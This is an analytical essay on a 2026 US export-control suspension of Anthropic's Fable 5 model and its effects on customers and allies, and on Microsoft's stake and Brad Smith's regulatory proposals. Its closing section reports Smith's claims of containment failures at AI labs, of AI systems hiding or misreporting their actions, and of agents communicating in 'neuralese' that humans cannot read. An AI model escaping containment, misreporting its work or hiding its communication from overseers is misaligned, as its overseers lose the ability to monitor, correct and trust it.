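These are good reasons to let officials act before they have a rule for the exact case. They don't show that the power itself must be open-ended, because other American laws let officials act quickly and still set a published trigger, a time limit or a review:

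- **Food recalls.** The Food and Drug Administration can order a company to stop distributing a food if there is a reasonable probability that it will cause serious harm. It must first give the company a chance to recall the food voluntarily, and it must offer a hearing within two days of the order.
- **Temporary denial orders.** BIS can suspend a company's right to export, without hearing from it first, to prevent an imminent violation. The initial order lasts at most 180 days. BIS publishes it in the Federal Register, and the company can appeal.
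- **Emergency surveillance.** The attorney general can authorise urgent surveillance of a suspected foreign agent before a judge has approved it, but must apply to a secret court within seven days.

None of these would have delayed the first step on 12 June. Under a two-day limit like the one for food, Anthropic would have had its hearing by Sunday 14 June, when its senior technical staff were in Washington anyway. Under the surveillance law, a judge can examine secret evidence without publishing it. A review could give the NSA's experts a lot of weight, so it would still be justified if officials objected that judges know too little about hacking to second-guess the agency.

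Unpredictable capabilities are the harder problem, because developers would learn little from a trigger as broad as "a serious risk to national security", and a narrow one might miss the next surprise. But a time limit would work equally well for a danger that nobody had foreseen, for example if an order lapsed after two weeks unless officials justified it to a reviewer. Even under a broad trigger, officials would have had to state whether the risk they were acting on was a jailbreak or foreign military intelligence.

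Discretion also lets officials delay action for reasons that may have nothing to do with security. By July, BIS had not added any names to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations, since October 2025. That was the longest gap since 2008, according to a think-tank count that S&P Global cited. The political news service Legis1 reported that critics in both parties saw the freeze as a sign that trade diplomacy with Beijing had taken priority over enforcement. The critics may be wrong about the motive, but BIS could show that more easily if it had published criteria.

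### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

At the hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government had any authority to make the next developer come forward. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June executive order, but he did not claim a power to compel testing.

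The order and the export controls are formally separate. The order makes the review voluntary, and no published rule penalizes a company for skipping it. But Kessler described the controls as a possible consequence of doing so.

A developer may lawfully release its model without the review, but if officials object afterwards, BIS can send a letter that takes effect at once, carries criminal penalties and has no end date. By then customers may have built products on the model. A delay of up to 30 days before release usually harms a company much less than a shutdown of unknown length after it, so a cautious company will submit the model and wait until officials seem satisfied, and the government never has to refuse permission.

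This is why critics such as the Center for American Progress call the system de facto licensing. It is worse for a developer than ordinary licensing in that it lacks the application form, published criteria and means of challenging a denial that a licensing regime normally has. But it is also weaker, because a developer can still refuse to comply, and lawyers doubt that export law covers customers who only use a model over the internet. A company with enough money and patience might defy the government and win in court.

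The administration has given two different answers to the charge. One is that it is not compelling companies. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement and refers to "working collaboratively with the private sector" (Federal Register, 2026). A White House official said in July that companies needed no permission to release a model. The other answer is that pressure is legitimate. When The Information asked Michael in October whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, he said they were, and added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

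The first answer is correct about the order's text. It is much less convincing as a description of the whole system, because Kessler and Michael both said publicly that the government could use export controls against companies that didn't cooperate. The best evidence for it would be a leading American developer that skipped the review, released a model above the threshold and faced no consequences. No such case is known, though the secrecy of the process would make one hard to spot.

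### The administration's position from August to December

In September, Klare (2026) wrote in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the government was becoming more "custodial". He cited the June executive order and a national security memorandum issued four days later, and contrasted them with the relative freedom Trump had at first given technology companies. The next few months only partly fit that reading, because officials took more interest in safety but relied on promises from companies and on their own discretion.

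Trump called the accord that six companies signed in September "morally binding" and praised their "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start". The one-page text mentions possible future "laws or regulations" but doesn't promise any. Trump also signed an executive order that day, but it directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

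On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other members include Michael, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four works for Commerce, the department that used the export power in June. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump did not specify the group's own powers.

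Michael became a vice chair, responsible for relations with AI companies and for how they report incidents. He gave his interview the day after the group's first full meeting and cited the Anthropic case as proof that the government would act. He said Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model and was under export controls within two hours. Based on the timings given in June, more than four hours appear to have passed between the demand and the letter. Michael may have been counting from the last call with Amodei.

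He also cited past limits on exporting encryption as a precedent. Those limits show that Washington has long treated software as something it can control, but they are a poor precedent for a private letter because they are in published regulations, which a company can read before it ships a product.

In November, Trump left room for some controls. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. His administration's rule on remote access to AI chips took effect the same day, so his objection to regulation evidently didn't extend to detailed rules for hardware that might help China.

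By early December there was no sign of a new statute or executive order on when a company may release a frontier model. Kessler's answer to Bera in July was still the clearest public guide to the consequences of skipping the federal review.

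## Effects on customers and foreign governments

Smith argued that businesses can't plan without rules and that foreign customers won't buy American AI unless they are confident that they will keep access to it. The Anthropic shutdown is the best available test of both points because it took a working product away from paying customers everywhere, but the test is limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days.

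### Customers who lost Fable 5

Anthropic reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers and said its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year, according to *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be* (Birchall, 2026). Those figures cover all of its models. It is not known how many businesses had started using Fable 5 by 12 June.

Probably few customers relied on Fable 5 when it was suspended. The research firm Gartner wrote in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* that the immediate impact was limited because sales had lasted only three days. GitHub (2026) also announced on launch day that Fable 5 would be off by default for organisations using its coding assistant, Copilot. To turn it on, an administrator had to let Anthropic keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days, a condition that didn't apply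 to the other Claude models in Copilot. Companies with strict data rules may still have been deciding whether to accept this when the model was suspended.

Customers lost access to Fable for nearly three weeks, and those who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited slightly longer, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article. In the meantime they could use Anthropic's older models, which had been its best public products a week earlier. Gartner advised companies to check each task before accepting Anthropic's automatic switch to those models, and listed OpenAI's and Google's models as alternatives. There are no public figures on how many customers switched to a competitor.

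Legion LegalTech, the firm that sued the government, is the clearest named example of an affected customer, although its claim to depend on Fable 5 is a strong one for such a new product.

The model that returned in July was also more restricted. Some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and more of their coding work. Others objected that subscribers would soon be able to spend only half their usage credits on it. The extra coding restrictions followed from Anthropic's settlement with the government, but the limit on credits looks like an ordinary commercial decision.

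Much of what experts wrote about business customers was advice. Gartner told companies to check their contracts for clauses on model availability and force majeure, which excuses a supplier when events beyond its control prevent delivery. It thought most contracts had not been written with a government suspension in mind. Brian Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, recommended that companies plan for the loss of an AI model as they would for other interruptions. Another Gartner note, *U.S. Export Control Restrictions on Anthropic Test Boards’ Sovereign Strategy*, called reliance on a single model a "fatal liability", which is hard to reconcile with the firm's view that the immediate impact was limited. No company is publicly known to have rewritten its contracts.

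Birchall also cites a survey by CUDO Compute, a cloud company with an interest in the subject. In Britain, 46 per cent of organisations said geopolitical instability was pushing them to keep AI work in their home market, compared with 36 per cent overall. But 43 per cent said cost and performance still outweighed sovereignty. Birchall presents the survey as showing opinion before the shutdown. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is Accenture's chief technology officer, said afterwards that most executives he spoke to still made the same calculation. He also said almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously before the shutdown.

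The documented harm to customers is small, but that doesn't refute Smith's criticism. If Commerce had acted six months after the launch, many more companies would have built products on Fable 5, and going back to an older model would have been much harder. The businesses most affected by uncertainty may also be the hardest to count, because a company that postpones a project has no reason to announce it.

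### Political reactions abroad

In France, Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a conservative candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". On the left, Jean-Luc Mélenchon talked about "a digital colony of the U.S."

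The Hormuz comparison expresses the fear of depending on a route that another country can close, but it exaggerates the immediate effect. Anthropic's European customers lost a three-day-old product and kept the older ones, whereas a blockade stops oil that economies already need. France's upcoming 2027 presidential election also gave candidates a reason to speak dramatically, but politicians who agreed on little else all thought the dependence was dangerous.

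Al Carns, an MP and former armed forces minister, made the complaint about British hospitals and researchers. Bracy quotes him in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*: "British companies were testing it. British hospitals were piloting it. Not any more." Carns also said British researchers had been studying the model, which is plausible because Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it before the launch. He named no hospital in the quoted remarks, and "piloting" suggests trials rather than routine care. Some later accounts left out the piloting and said only that hospitals had lost crucial technology.

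Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised British regulation for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026).

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, was calmer. In Ireland on 14 June, on his way to the G7 summit in France, he said that "nobody has done anything wrong" but that countries would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he added, according to Gillies and Ma's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). He later said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

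European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the episode illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty, but also said that measures should not discriminate against partners.

### Whether Europe misread the order

Like Smith, Marc Benioff of Salesforce thought foreigners had misread the order. Hours before Smith's interview appeared, Benioff told an audience that he felt "good" about the government's decision and that Europe had wrongly seen it as hostile.

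Smith and Benioff both supported the government's decision to act and thought Europe had misread it. Smith also complained about missing rules, which Benioff's reported remarks don't contradict. Nolan described Benioff as echoing Smith, but The Next Web's *Microsoft's Brad Smith* (2026) mistakenly said that Benioff "took the other side".

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both run companies that sell to worried foreign customers. Both also belonged to the new AI for Good Global Commission. Benioff was its co-chair, and its first meeting was due in Geneva the day before the interview appeared (Carey, 2026, *Salesforce CEO Co-Chairs Global AI Commission*).

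Some Europeans saw hostility. Xavier Albertini, a member of the French National Assembly, told the chamber that cybersecurity was a pretext for "a strategy of domination". Smith and Benioff can fairly reply that American customers lost Fable 5 too.

Roland Lescure, France's economy minister, replied to Albertini that the order had forced companies everywhere to do without the model, "including American ones", and might have backfired on the United States, according to the Assemblée nationale's official record, *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*. He predicted that Washington would have to adjust the decision within days, but he still wanted France to invest in its own AI. Lescure and Carney both objected to one government being able to remove the technology at all, whether or not the United States was hostile.

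Smith's explanation may make that problem worse. A customer in Lyon who loses a model because of an unrelated dispute in Washington cannot see the risk coming, and good relations between France and the United States offer little protection. The order's wording also gave foreigners a reason to feel singled out. IAPP's essay *The Anthropic episode* doubts that the episode was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, but it accepts the criticism that the order sorted people by nationality and not by threat.

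### What governments and companies did afterwards

Several plans that people connect with the shutdown came before it. Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed its technological sovereignty package, which covered chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software. Carney launched a $2.3 billion national AI strategy on 4 June, eight days before the order, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The strategy included a national supercomputer and a goal of raising the share of businesses using AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034. Bracy mentions a Wired article about dozens of European governments, companies and other organisations that were leaving American technology firms or planning to.

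France's response is harder to attribute to the order. Days after the order, Lescure told the Assembly that the prime minister had that morning announced another €650 million for France 2030, a state investment programme. The money was for research, infrastructure and companies, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*. Lescure offered this as an answer to the shutdown, but in the exchange with Albertini he said the new investment was in line with earlier plans. It also came just before VivaTech, a large annual technology fair in Paris, where he promised there would be more announcements. The order may have affected the amount or the presentation, but it probably wasn't the reason for the investment.

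Lescure also announced that France's domestic intelligence agency would replace the American data company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision. This is a real procurement decision, but the order against Anthropic probably didn't prompt it. A government can't choose and prepare a new intelligence system over a weekend, and the order had nothing to do with Palantir's software.

The responses most clearly traceable to the shutdown were attempts to get more reliable access to American models. At the G7 summit, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" arrangement that would exempt allies from the block, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026). No such scheme is known to have followed. In late June, Austria wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, proposing that the EU explore hosting Anthropic, as The News International's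 *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026) reported.

Hosting models abroad would not have solved the problem by itself, because the June order also covered copies held there. Austrian users could have used a copy in Vienna only if Commerce had allowed it or Anthropic had defied American law. Moving the whole company abroad would be a much bigger step, and Anthropic would still need permission to take its models.

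By September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The agency still wanted American models, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* noted that it lacked the latest version of Mythos, 5.1.

The largest commercial deal to follow was Microsoft's agreement on 21 July to spend billions of dollars on the European computing infrastructure of Mistral, the leading French AI developer. Dastin wrote in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that the push for sovereign AI was years old and that the shutdown had made it more urgent. That seems about right, since a deal of this size usually takes longer than five weeks to negotiate, and this one linked a European supplier with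 an American one instead of replacing the American one.

The reactions show that foreign governments lost confidence in American supply and that existing plans for alternatives gained support. They don't show that buyers left, partly because buyers had few good options. Birchall noted that Mistral still trailed its American rivals on frontier models. None of this measures lasting commercial harm, which would appear as cancelled contracts, lost bids or a fall in foreign sales that began in June and had no better explanation.

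### What "technology assurance" would require

Smith proposed "a level of technology assurance" to address the loss of confidence. He described this as "both access to markets and access to supply", meaning that American companies could sell abroad and their customers could rely on continued service. He said the two go together, presumably because a country that fears being cut off has a reason to favour local suppliers. He did not say what rules or promises would provide the assurance.

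Companies can give foreign customers some assurance. In April 2025, Smith promised that Microsoft would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Microsoft vows to protect European operations and unveils data centre expansion*. If Microsoft lost, European partners could use code stored in Switzerland. But this promise would not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic controls that model and the June order took effect long before a court could have ruled on it.

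Governments would have to provide the rest. Published rules could remove several, but not all, of the risks that the June cases exposed.

| What a foreign customer might fear | What published rules could do | What risk would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A model disappears within hours | Require notice, or time for existing customers to move their work | Officials would want an exception for emergencies, and they thought June was one |
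| Nobody knows which models are at risk | State which capabilities or faults can trigger an order | A new danger may not fit the description |
| Americans get access back first | Set criteria that foreign hospitals, banks and agencies can meet | Officials could still refuse a particular country |
| A customer has no way to object | Give customers, as well as developers, a right to a quick review | A review might uphold the order |
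| The next president changes the policy | Put the limits in a statute | Congress could amend it |
| The developer withdraws the model or weakens it | Nothing, unless the rules cover private contracts | The customer depends on its contract |

Businesses would probably care most about advance notice. A company with 60 days' notice can test a replacement and warn its own customers, even if it dislikes the reason. A foreign government that objects to the US having this power at all might still prefer to buy from Mistral, even if the American rules were clear.

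After the shutdown, some European experts wanted joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe couldn't compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. A treaty or trade agreement would fit Smith's idea better than domestic rules alone, since it could commit Washington to consult allies before cutting them off. But governments sometimes break trade agreements, and most of these agreements allow exceptions for national security, the reason Commerce gave in June.

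A customer is best protected if it holds its own copy of a model. Under the Mistral deal, businesses with independent data centres can run Mistral's open models themselves, and Microsoft says some customers will be able to use its models while disconnected from the internet. An order to stop serving foreigners over an API would not disable such a copy. The customer would give up some capability and would still need hardware. Mistral's data centres rely on Nvidia chips designed in the United States, and since November American rules have restricted which companies foreign data centres may serve with advanced chips.

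## Microsoft's commercial interests and its record on AI regulation

Smith warned that foreign customers might stop buying, and Microsoft earns almost half its revenue abroad. It also owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic and sells their models. These interests help explain why he spoke up and are a reason to look for support from people who don't share them, though they don't show that his criticism is wrong.

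### Microsoft's stake in the dispute

Microsoft held about 25 per cent of OpenAI in June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators and investors. It had invested $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors in October 2025 that the investment was worth roughly ten times what Microsoft had put in.

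OpenAI is also a very large customer, and brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, about 7 per cent of total revenue, through cloud contracts and a share of OpenAI's own sales. The proportion is rising. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) put the figure for the next quarter at $10 billion, or 11 per cent, more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cited an outside analysis of Microsoft's filings, which estimated that around 70 per cent of its AI revenue depended on OpenAI.

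Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is newer and smaller. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on the investment for the quarter that included the June shutdown.

Microsoft sells Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Foundry, its service for building AI applications, and uses them in its Copilot assistants. It told investors in January 2026 that more than 1,500 customers had used models from both companies on Foundry, and it reported in April that the number had doubled in a quarter. The office version of Copilot had more than 30 million paid seats by July.

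Microsoft also has its own models, and it introduced the first ones in autumn 2025, including a general-purpose model called MAI-1 preview, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). A year later it was aiming to trail the best models by only three to six months while spending far less on training, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary for investors. At that distance, Microsoft could watch OpenAI and Anthropic go through a government review before its own models were strong enough to need one.

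Foreign sales are Microsoft's largest interest. Customers outside the United States supplied $161.0 billion of its $331.8 billion in revenue in the year to June 2026. Much of that revenue comes from products that have little to do with frontier models, such as Windows, office software and games, but customers who stop trusting American suppliers may reconsider all their purchases. Microsoft has also spent heavily on the assumption that foreign customers will stay. Fortune reported that the company planned to increase its European data-centre capacity by 40 per cent in two years, with expansion in 16 countries.

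Clearer rules would affect each of these businesses differently.

| Interest | How clearer rules would help | How they could cost Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Its stake in OpenAI and sales to it | Release dates would be easier to predict | A slow licensing process could delay models for longer than the 13-day hold on GPT-5.6 |
| Its investment in Anthropic | Anthropic would be less likely to lose a product overnight | Strict tests of safeguards could keep Anthropic's strongest models off the market |
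| Selling other developers' models | Customers could build on a new model with less fear of losing it | Customers would have less reason to pay for a choice of models as insurance |
| Its own models | Microsoft would know in advance what they had to pass | It would have to do the testing and reporting itself |
| Sales abroad | Buyers could rely on supply, if the rules protected it | A clear rule might restrict sales more than the current uncertainty does |

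US export rules have already put Microsoft's foreign sales at risk. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule was public and detailed, but in February 2025 Smith urged the new administration to loosen it because it limited the export of AI chips to many friendly countries. Microsoft's 2026 annual report still listed a possible replacement for the rule as a risk. The company evidently wants rules that are clear and also let it sell abroad, which fits Smith's remark in July that "access to markets and access to supply" go together.

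Microsoft filed that report less than three weeks after *Fortune* published the interview. In it, the company warned shareholders that governments might restrict "cross-border access to advanced AI models", and that shifting export controls could "accelerate sovereignty initiatives" among foreign customers. This was much the same message as Smith gave the press. The warning isn't evidence that any customers had left, because companies tend to list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

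Microsoft would probably gain from rules that set deadlines and protected existing customers, and lose from a slow licensing regime or clear limits on foreign access. Smith's call for light-touch regulation is what one would expect from a company in that position.

### Whether Microsoft's products lost Fable 5

Microsoft's products almost certainly lost Fable 5 in June, when Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. At the time, Microsoft was offering it through its cloud and in the coding assistant of GitHub, which it owns. DeepLearning.AI reported that the cloud customers got it back slightly later than Anthropic's own customers, so they must have lost it.

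The number of Microsoft customers using Fable 5 and the cost of the shutdown to the company are not public. The direct loss was probably small, because few customers relied on the model and Microsoft had others to offer.

Microsoft could gain from an isolated shutdown, because Foundry customers can switch to a rival's model without changing cloud provider, while a customer who buys from a single developer loses its best model. Gartner's advice to line up alternative models was therefore good for Foundry. Microsoft would lose this advantage if foreign customers came to distrust American clouds as a whole, which was the larger danger Smith addressed in July.

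### What Smith said about regulation from 2019 to 2026

Smith was asking governments to regulate his industry long before the June cases. In 2019 he complained that "almost no technology has gone so entirely unregulated, for so long, as digital technology", according to Michigan Public's *Microsoft President* (2019).

Smith presented his first detailed plan for advanced AI, a five-point blueprint, in Washington on 25 May 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for a new federal agency the week before, and Smith agreed. The agency would define a class of powerful models. Before releasing one, a developer would have to tell the agency about its tests and meet safety requirements. "AI will require a license," Smith said, as GeekWire reported. Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft*, compared the proposed rules to the safeguards banks use against fraud and terrorism.

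He gave more detail to a Senate subcommittee that September. Smith (2023), in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, backed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, which would create an independent oversight body. His version had several parts:

- Developers of a "discrete class of highly capable, frontier AI models" would need a licence.
- To get one, they might have to test models before release, give notice of large training runs and look for dangerous capabilities.
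- Companies that run AI data centres, including Microsoft, would need a licence of their own. They would have to meet security standards and check who their customers were, a duty known as Know Your Customer (KYC).
- Developers of highly capable models would have to run them on licensed clouds.
- Countries with shared safety goals would accept each other's evaluations, much as an airliner can fly from Brussels to New York without a refit.

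In 2023, Smith told the senators that the risks were too important to leave to self-regulation alone. He supported a licensing law and "a new generation of export controls" to keep frontier models from adversaries, so his complaint in July 2026 was not that Washington had applied export law to a model. He had also urged Congress to put the necessary powers in place "ahead of time". Congress didn't, and nearly three years later he told *Fortune* that the government lacked the tools it needed.

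The 2023 testimony was also far more specific than the interview. Smith proposed who should decide, roughly which models the rules should cover, and what kind of testing they should require. But he proposed no deadline for the regulator's decisions and no way for developers to appeal them, two of the gaps that mattered most to Anthropic in June.

By the time Smith returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, the main subject had become competition with China. He argued that the outcome would depend above all on whose technology the rest of the world adopted. He was therefore concerned about foreign buyers more than a year before the Anthropic order, though the order gave him a much better example.

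In February 2026, Smith seemed to say something quite different at the India AI Impact Summit. He said that AI companies could act responsibly on matters such as child safety and the future of work without a law requiring it, and that they know the right thing to do while governments debate legislation (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*).

Smith's remark in India is compatible with his 2023 warning about self-regulation, though the two seem to conflict. In India he was talking about children and jobs, and in 2023 he was talking about the release of frontier models. A company can also behave well before a law requires it to and still want the law, if only because its competitors may behave worse. The remark would be a reversal if he had applied it to dangerous models, but in Hersey's account he did not.

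In June 2026, Smith criticised AI companies that ask for a treaty while racing ahead with development. He was questioning other companies' sincerity, and his criticism doesn't show what rules he wanted in the United States.

Smith's tone was softer in July 2026 than in 2023. He still thought the government should assess frontier models before release, and Microsoft had recently agreed to let CAISI examine its own. But in Nolan's account of the interview, he mentioned neither a licence nor a new agency, and he warned against being "heavy-handed". The interview is too short to show whether he had changed his mind about licensing or saw no point in asking for it from an administration that had just ruled out using its own executive order to create a licensing requirement.

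Smith has therefore been fairly consistent in supporting checks before release and legal powers to carry them out, but less consistent about how strong those powers should be.

### The charge that large companies want rules to hold back rivals

Critics have long suspected that big AI companies ask for regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller competitors can't. In October 2023, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were encouraging fears of human extinction to win burdensome rules. He was describing the industry in general, not Microsoft alone.

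GeekWire wrote on the day Microsoft released its 2023 blueprint that a licensing system would create barriers that could protect established companies like Microsoft. Microsoft already had nearly 350 employees working on how to govern new technologies. A start-up with 20 engineers would have to hire lawyers and testers before it could sell anything.

The plan for licensed clouds favoured Microsoft more directly. If developers of highly capable models had to use a licensed data centre, they would have to rent from a company that had already met the security standards or pay to meet them themselves. Microsoft would face the same requirements, so it was also asking for regulation of its own business. But unlike a small cloud company, it could spread the cost over millions of customers.

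Smith's proposals were narrower than this criticism suggests. He told the Senate that most AI models did discrete tasks, such as translation, and needed no new legislation. He also asked lawmakers to consider the effect on open-source developers, but didn't say how to protect them. The proposals Microsoft published later in 2026 also exempt smaller developers.

An exemption based on company size would cover a start-up even if it built a very dangerous model. Basing the exemption on a model's capabilities would avoid that problem, but a start-up would then face the full cost of compliance as soon as it caught up with the leaders and became a serious competitor. Any rule strict enough to matter will probably burden some small companies, so lawmakers have to decide whether the added safety justifies that burden.

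The accusation also fits Smith's July complaint less well than it fits his 2023 plan, because in July he was asking the government to publish its rules. Secrecy favours companies with good access to officials, and within weeks Microsoft was among the companies that the White House showed its unpublished framework. Publishing the text would have given smaller developers information that Microsoft already had, so if Microsoft mainly wanted protection from them, it had a reason not to complain.

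The charge is stronger against the other half of his complaint, that the rules are incomplete. Filling the gaps could mean more tests, reports and security requirements, which cost small companies proportionately more. But some of the missing rules, such as a deadline for officials and a right of appeal, would help a start-up at least as much as Microsoft, because a start-up can't send a team of engineers to Washington for two weeks.

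A commercial motive also doesn't make Smith's criticism false. Anyone can check most of what he said about the written rules by reading them.

### Which claims have support from people without Microsoft's interests

Smith's claim that the rules are neither transparent nor complete has the most independent support. The Congressional Research Service, House members from both parties, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, the Cato Institute and the Center for American Progress all pointed to gaps or secrecy in the rules. None of them sells AI models, and Cato and the Center for American Progress seldom agree about regulation.

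Legal scholars partly support the claim that export control was the only tool. According to the essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the alternatives were even weaker, but it was also doubtful that export law reached ordinary customers. The essay therefore supports Smith's view that the government lacked proper tools more than his assumption that it could use export control.

The claim that businesses can't plan has less independent evidence behind it. Many of the warnings came from research firms and lawyers who sell advice about this kind of risk, and Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, was trying to win its case. The claim is still plausible, since a company can hardly plan around a rule it isn't allowed to read, but nobody has measured how many projects the uncertainty delayed.

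Foreign politicians confirmed that the shutdown had damaged confidence in American suppliers. They had no reason to help Microsoft's sales, though many wanted public support for AI companies in their own countries. Microsoft's results so far show little sign that customers are acting on their doubts. In the quarter after the shutdown, Azure's revenue grew 48 per cent from a year earlier, according to Microsoft's earnings release, *FY27 Q1*. The value of Microsoft's signed but unfulfilled business contracts rose 73 per cent to $677 billion.

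These are worldwide totals, so enormous orders from AI developers could hide the loss of European hospitals or ministries as customers. Large organisations also take years to change cloud providers. But if foreign buyers had begun to leave in large numbers, Microsoft would be one of the first companies to notice and would have a strong incentive to say so when asking Washington for better rules.

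There is little independent evidence about the American government's intentions. Roland Lescure, France's economy minister, pointed out that American companies had lost Fable 5 too. He had no motive to excuse Washington, but he could not know what officials had intended.

Smith's claim that Washington was right to act has the weakest independent support. The government has kept its evidence secret, and Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's report, thought the response was out of proportion. Smith's endorsement adds little because Microsoft has reasons to be generous to the officials who issued the order. It owns a quarter of Anthropic's main rival, and it told investors that it earns "substantial revenue from government contracts". Its investment in Anthropic gives it a reason to be less generous, but it has much less at stake there.

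## The rules Microsoft has proposed since July

In July Smith asked for better tools and "enough of a touch" to do what was needed. On 8 December, in a blog post and a speech in Washington, he asked Congress to require government testing of the strongest models and to let officials stop a release. Microsoft set out the details in a white paper, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026).

### The October interviews

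Smith first became more specific in mid-October, in interviews with the BBC and other news organisations. He told the BBC, "Your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI," according to *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026). *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* (Revell, 2026) reports that he also said in the interviews that milk is subject to more safety rules than AI.

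He had three demands, which Mills (2026), in *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith*, listed:

- Companies must report incidents in which AI causes harm.
- AI systems must have "emergency brakes" that can shut them down if they go rogue.
- Governments must lead an independent evaluation of AI products before they go on sale.

The comparison exaggerates a little, because AI developers face some safety rules, including the European Union's AI Act. But milk is a good example of what Smith found missing in July. Grade A pasteurised milk in the United States may contain at most 20,000 bacteria per millilitre, and any dairy can look up that limit and test its milk against it. AI developers can't do this with the threshold for a covered frontier model, because that threshold is classified.

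The three demands would have made little difference to Fable 5 in June. As far as the public knows, Amazon's finding had not harmed anyone, so there was no incident to report. Anthropic could already switch the model off within hours, and the government had helped test it before the launch. Smith intended his brakes for a different danger, AI systems that act against their operators' instructions, which also became a main theme of his December proposals.

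### Why Smith asked for more in December

Smith wrote in the blog post that "AI is slipping beyond our control." According to Raw Story's *Microsoft sends shivers online with 'insane' AI admission* (2026), he called the loss of human control a "practical problem" and cited both containment failures at leading laboratories and AI systems that had hidden or misreported what they were doing.

Recent events gave some support to his warning. ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026) described a month of cyberattacks and outages, some linked to AI agents, that disrupted government agencies, banks and travel companies. The NSA had also warned that discoveries by leading AI companies threatened the cryptography that protects sensitive information. Microsoft and other technology companies then urged organisations to move quickly to stronger encryption, according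 to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026), a Reuters report.

The sentence that drew the most attention online was less well supported. Smith wrote that AI agents were beginning to seek one another out and communicate in "neuralese", a language humans don't understand. Researchers usually use "neuralese" to mean a model's internal numerical representations, not reasoning it writes out in words. Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, called Smith's sentence "an unusually strong statement". Smith gave no example in the quoted passage, but the case for testing models doesn't depend on this claim.

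Smith also praised the Trump administration for informally pressing laboratories to delay releases or add tests, though he thought this would not be enough by itself. In July he had complained about regulation of roughly this kind, but he had also thought officials were right to act over Fable 5. In both months he held that officials were doing something necessary without a proper law behind them.

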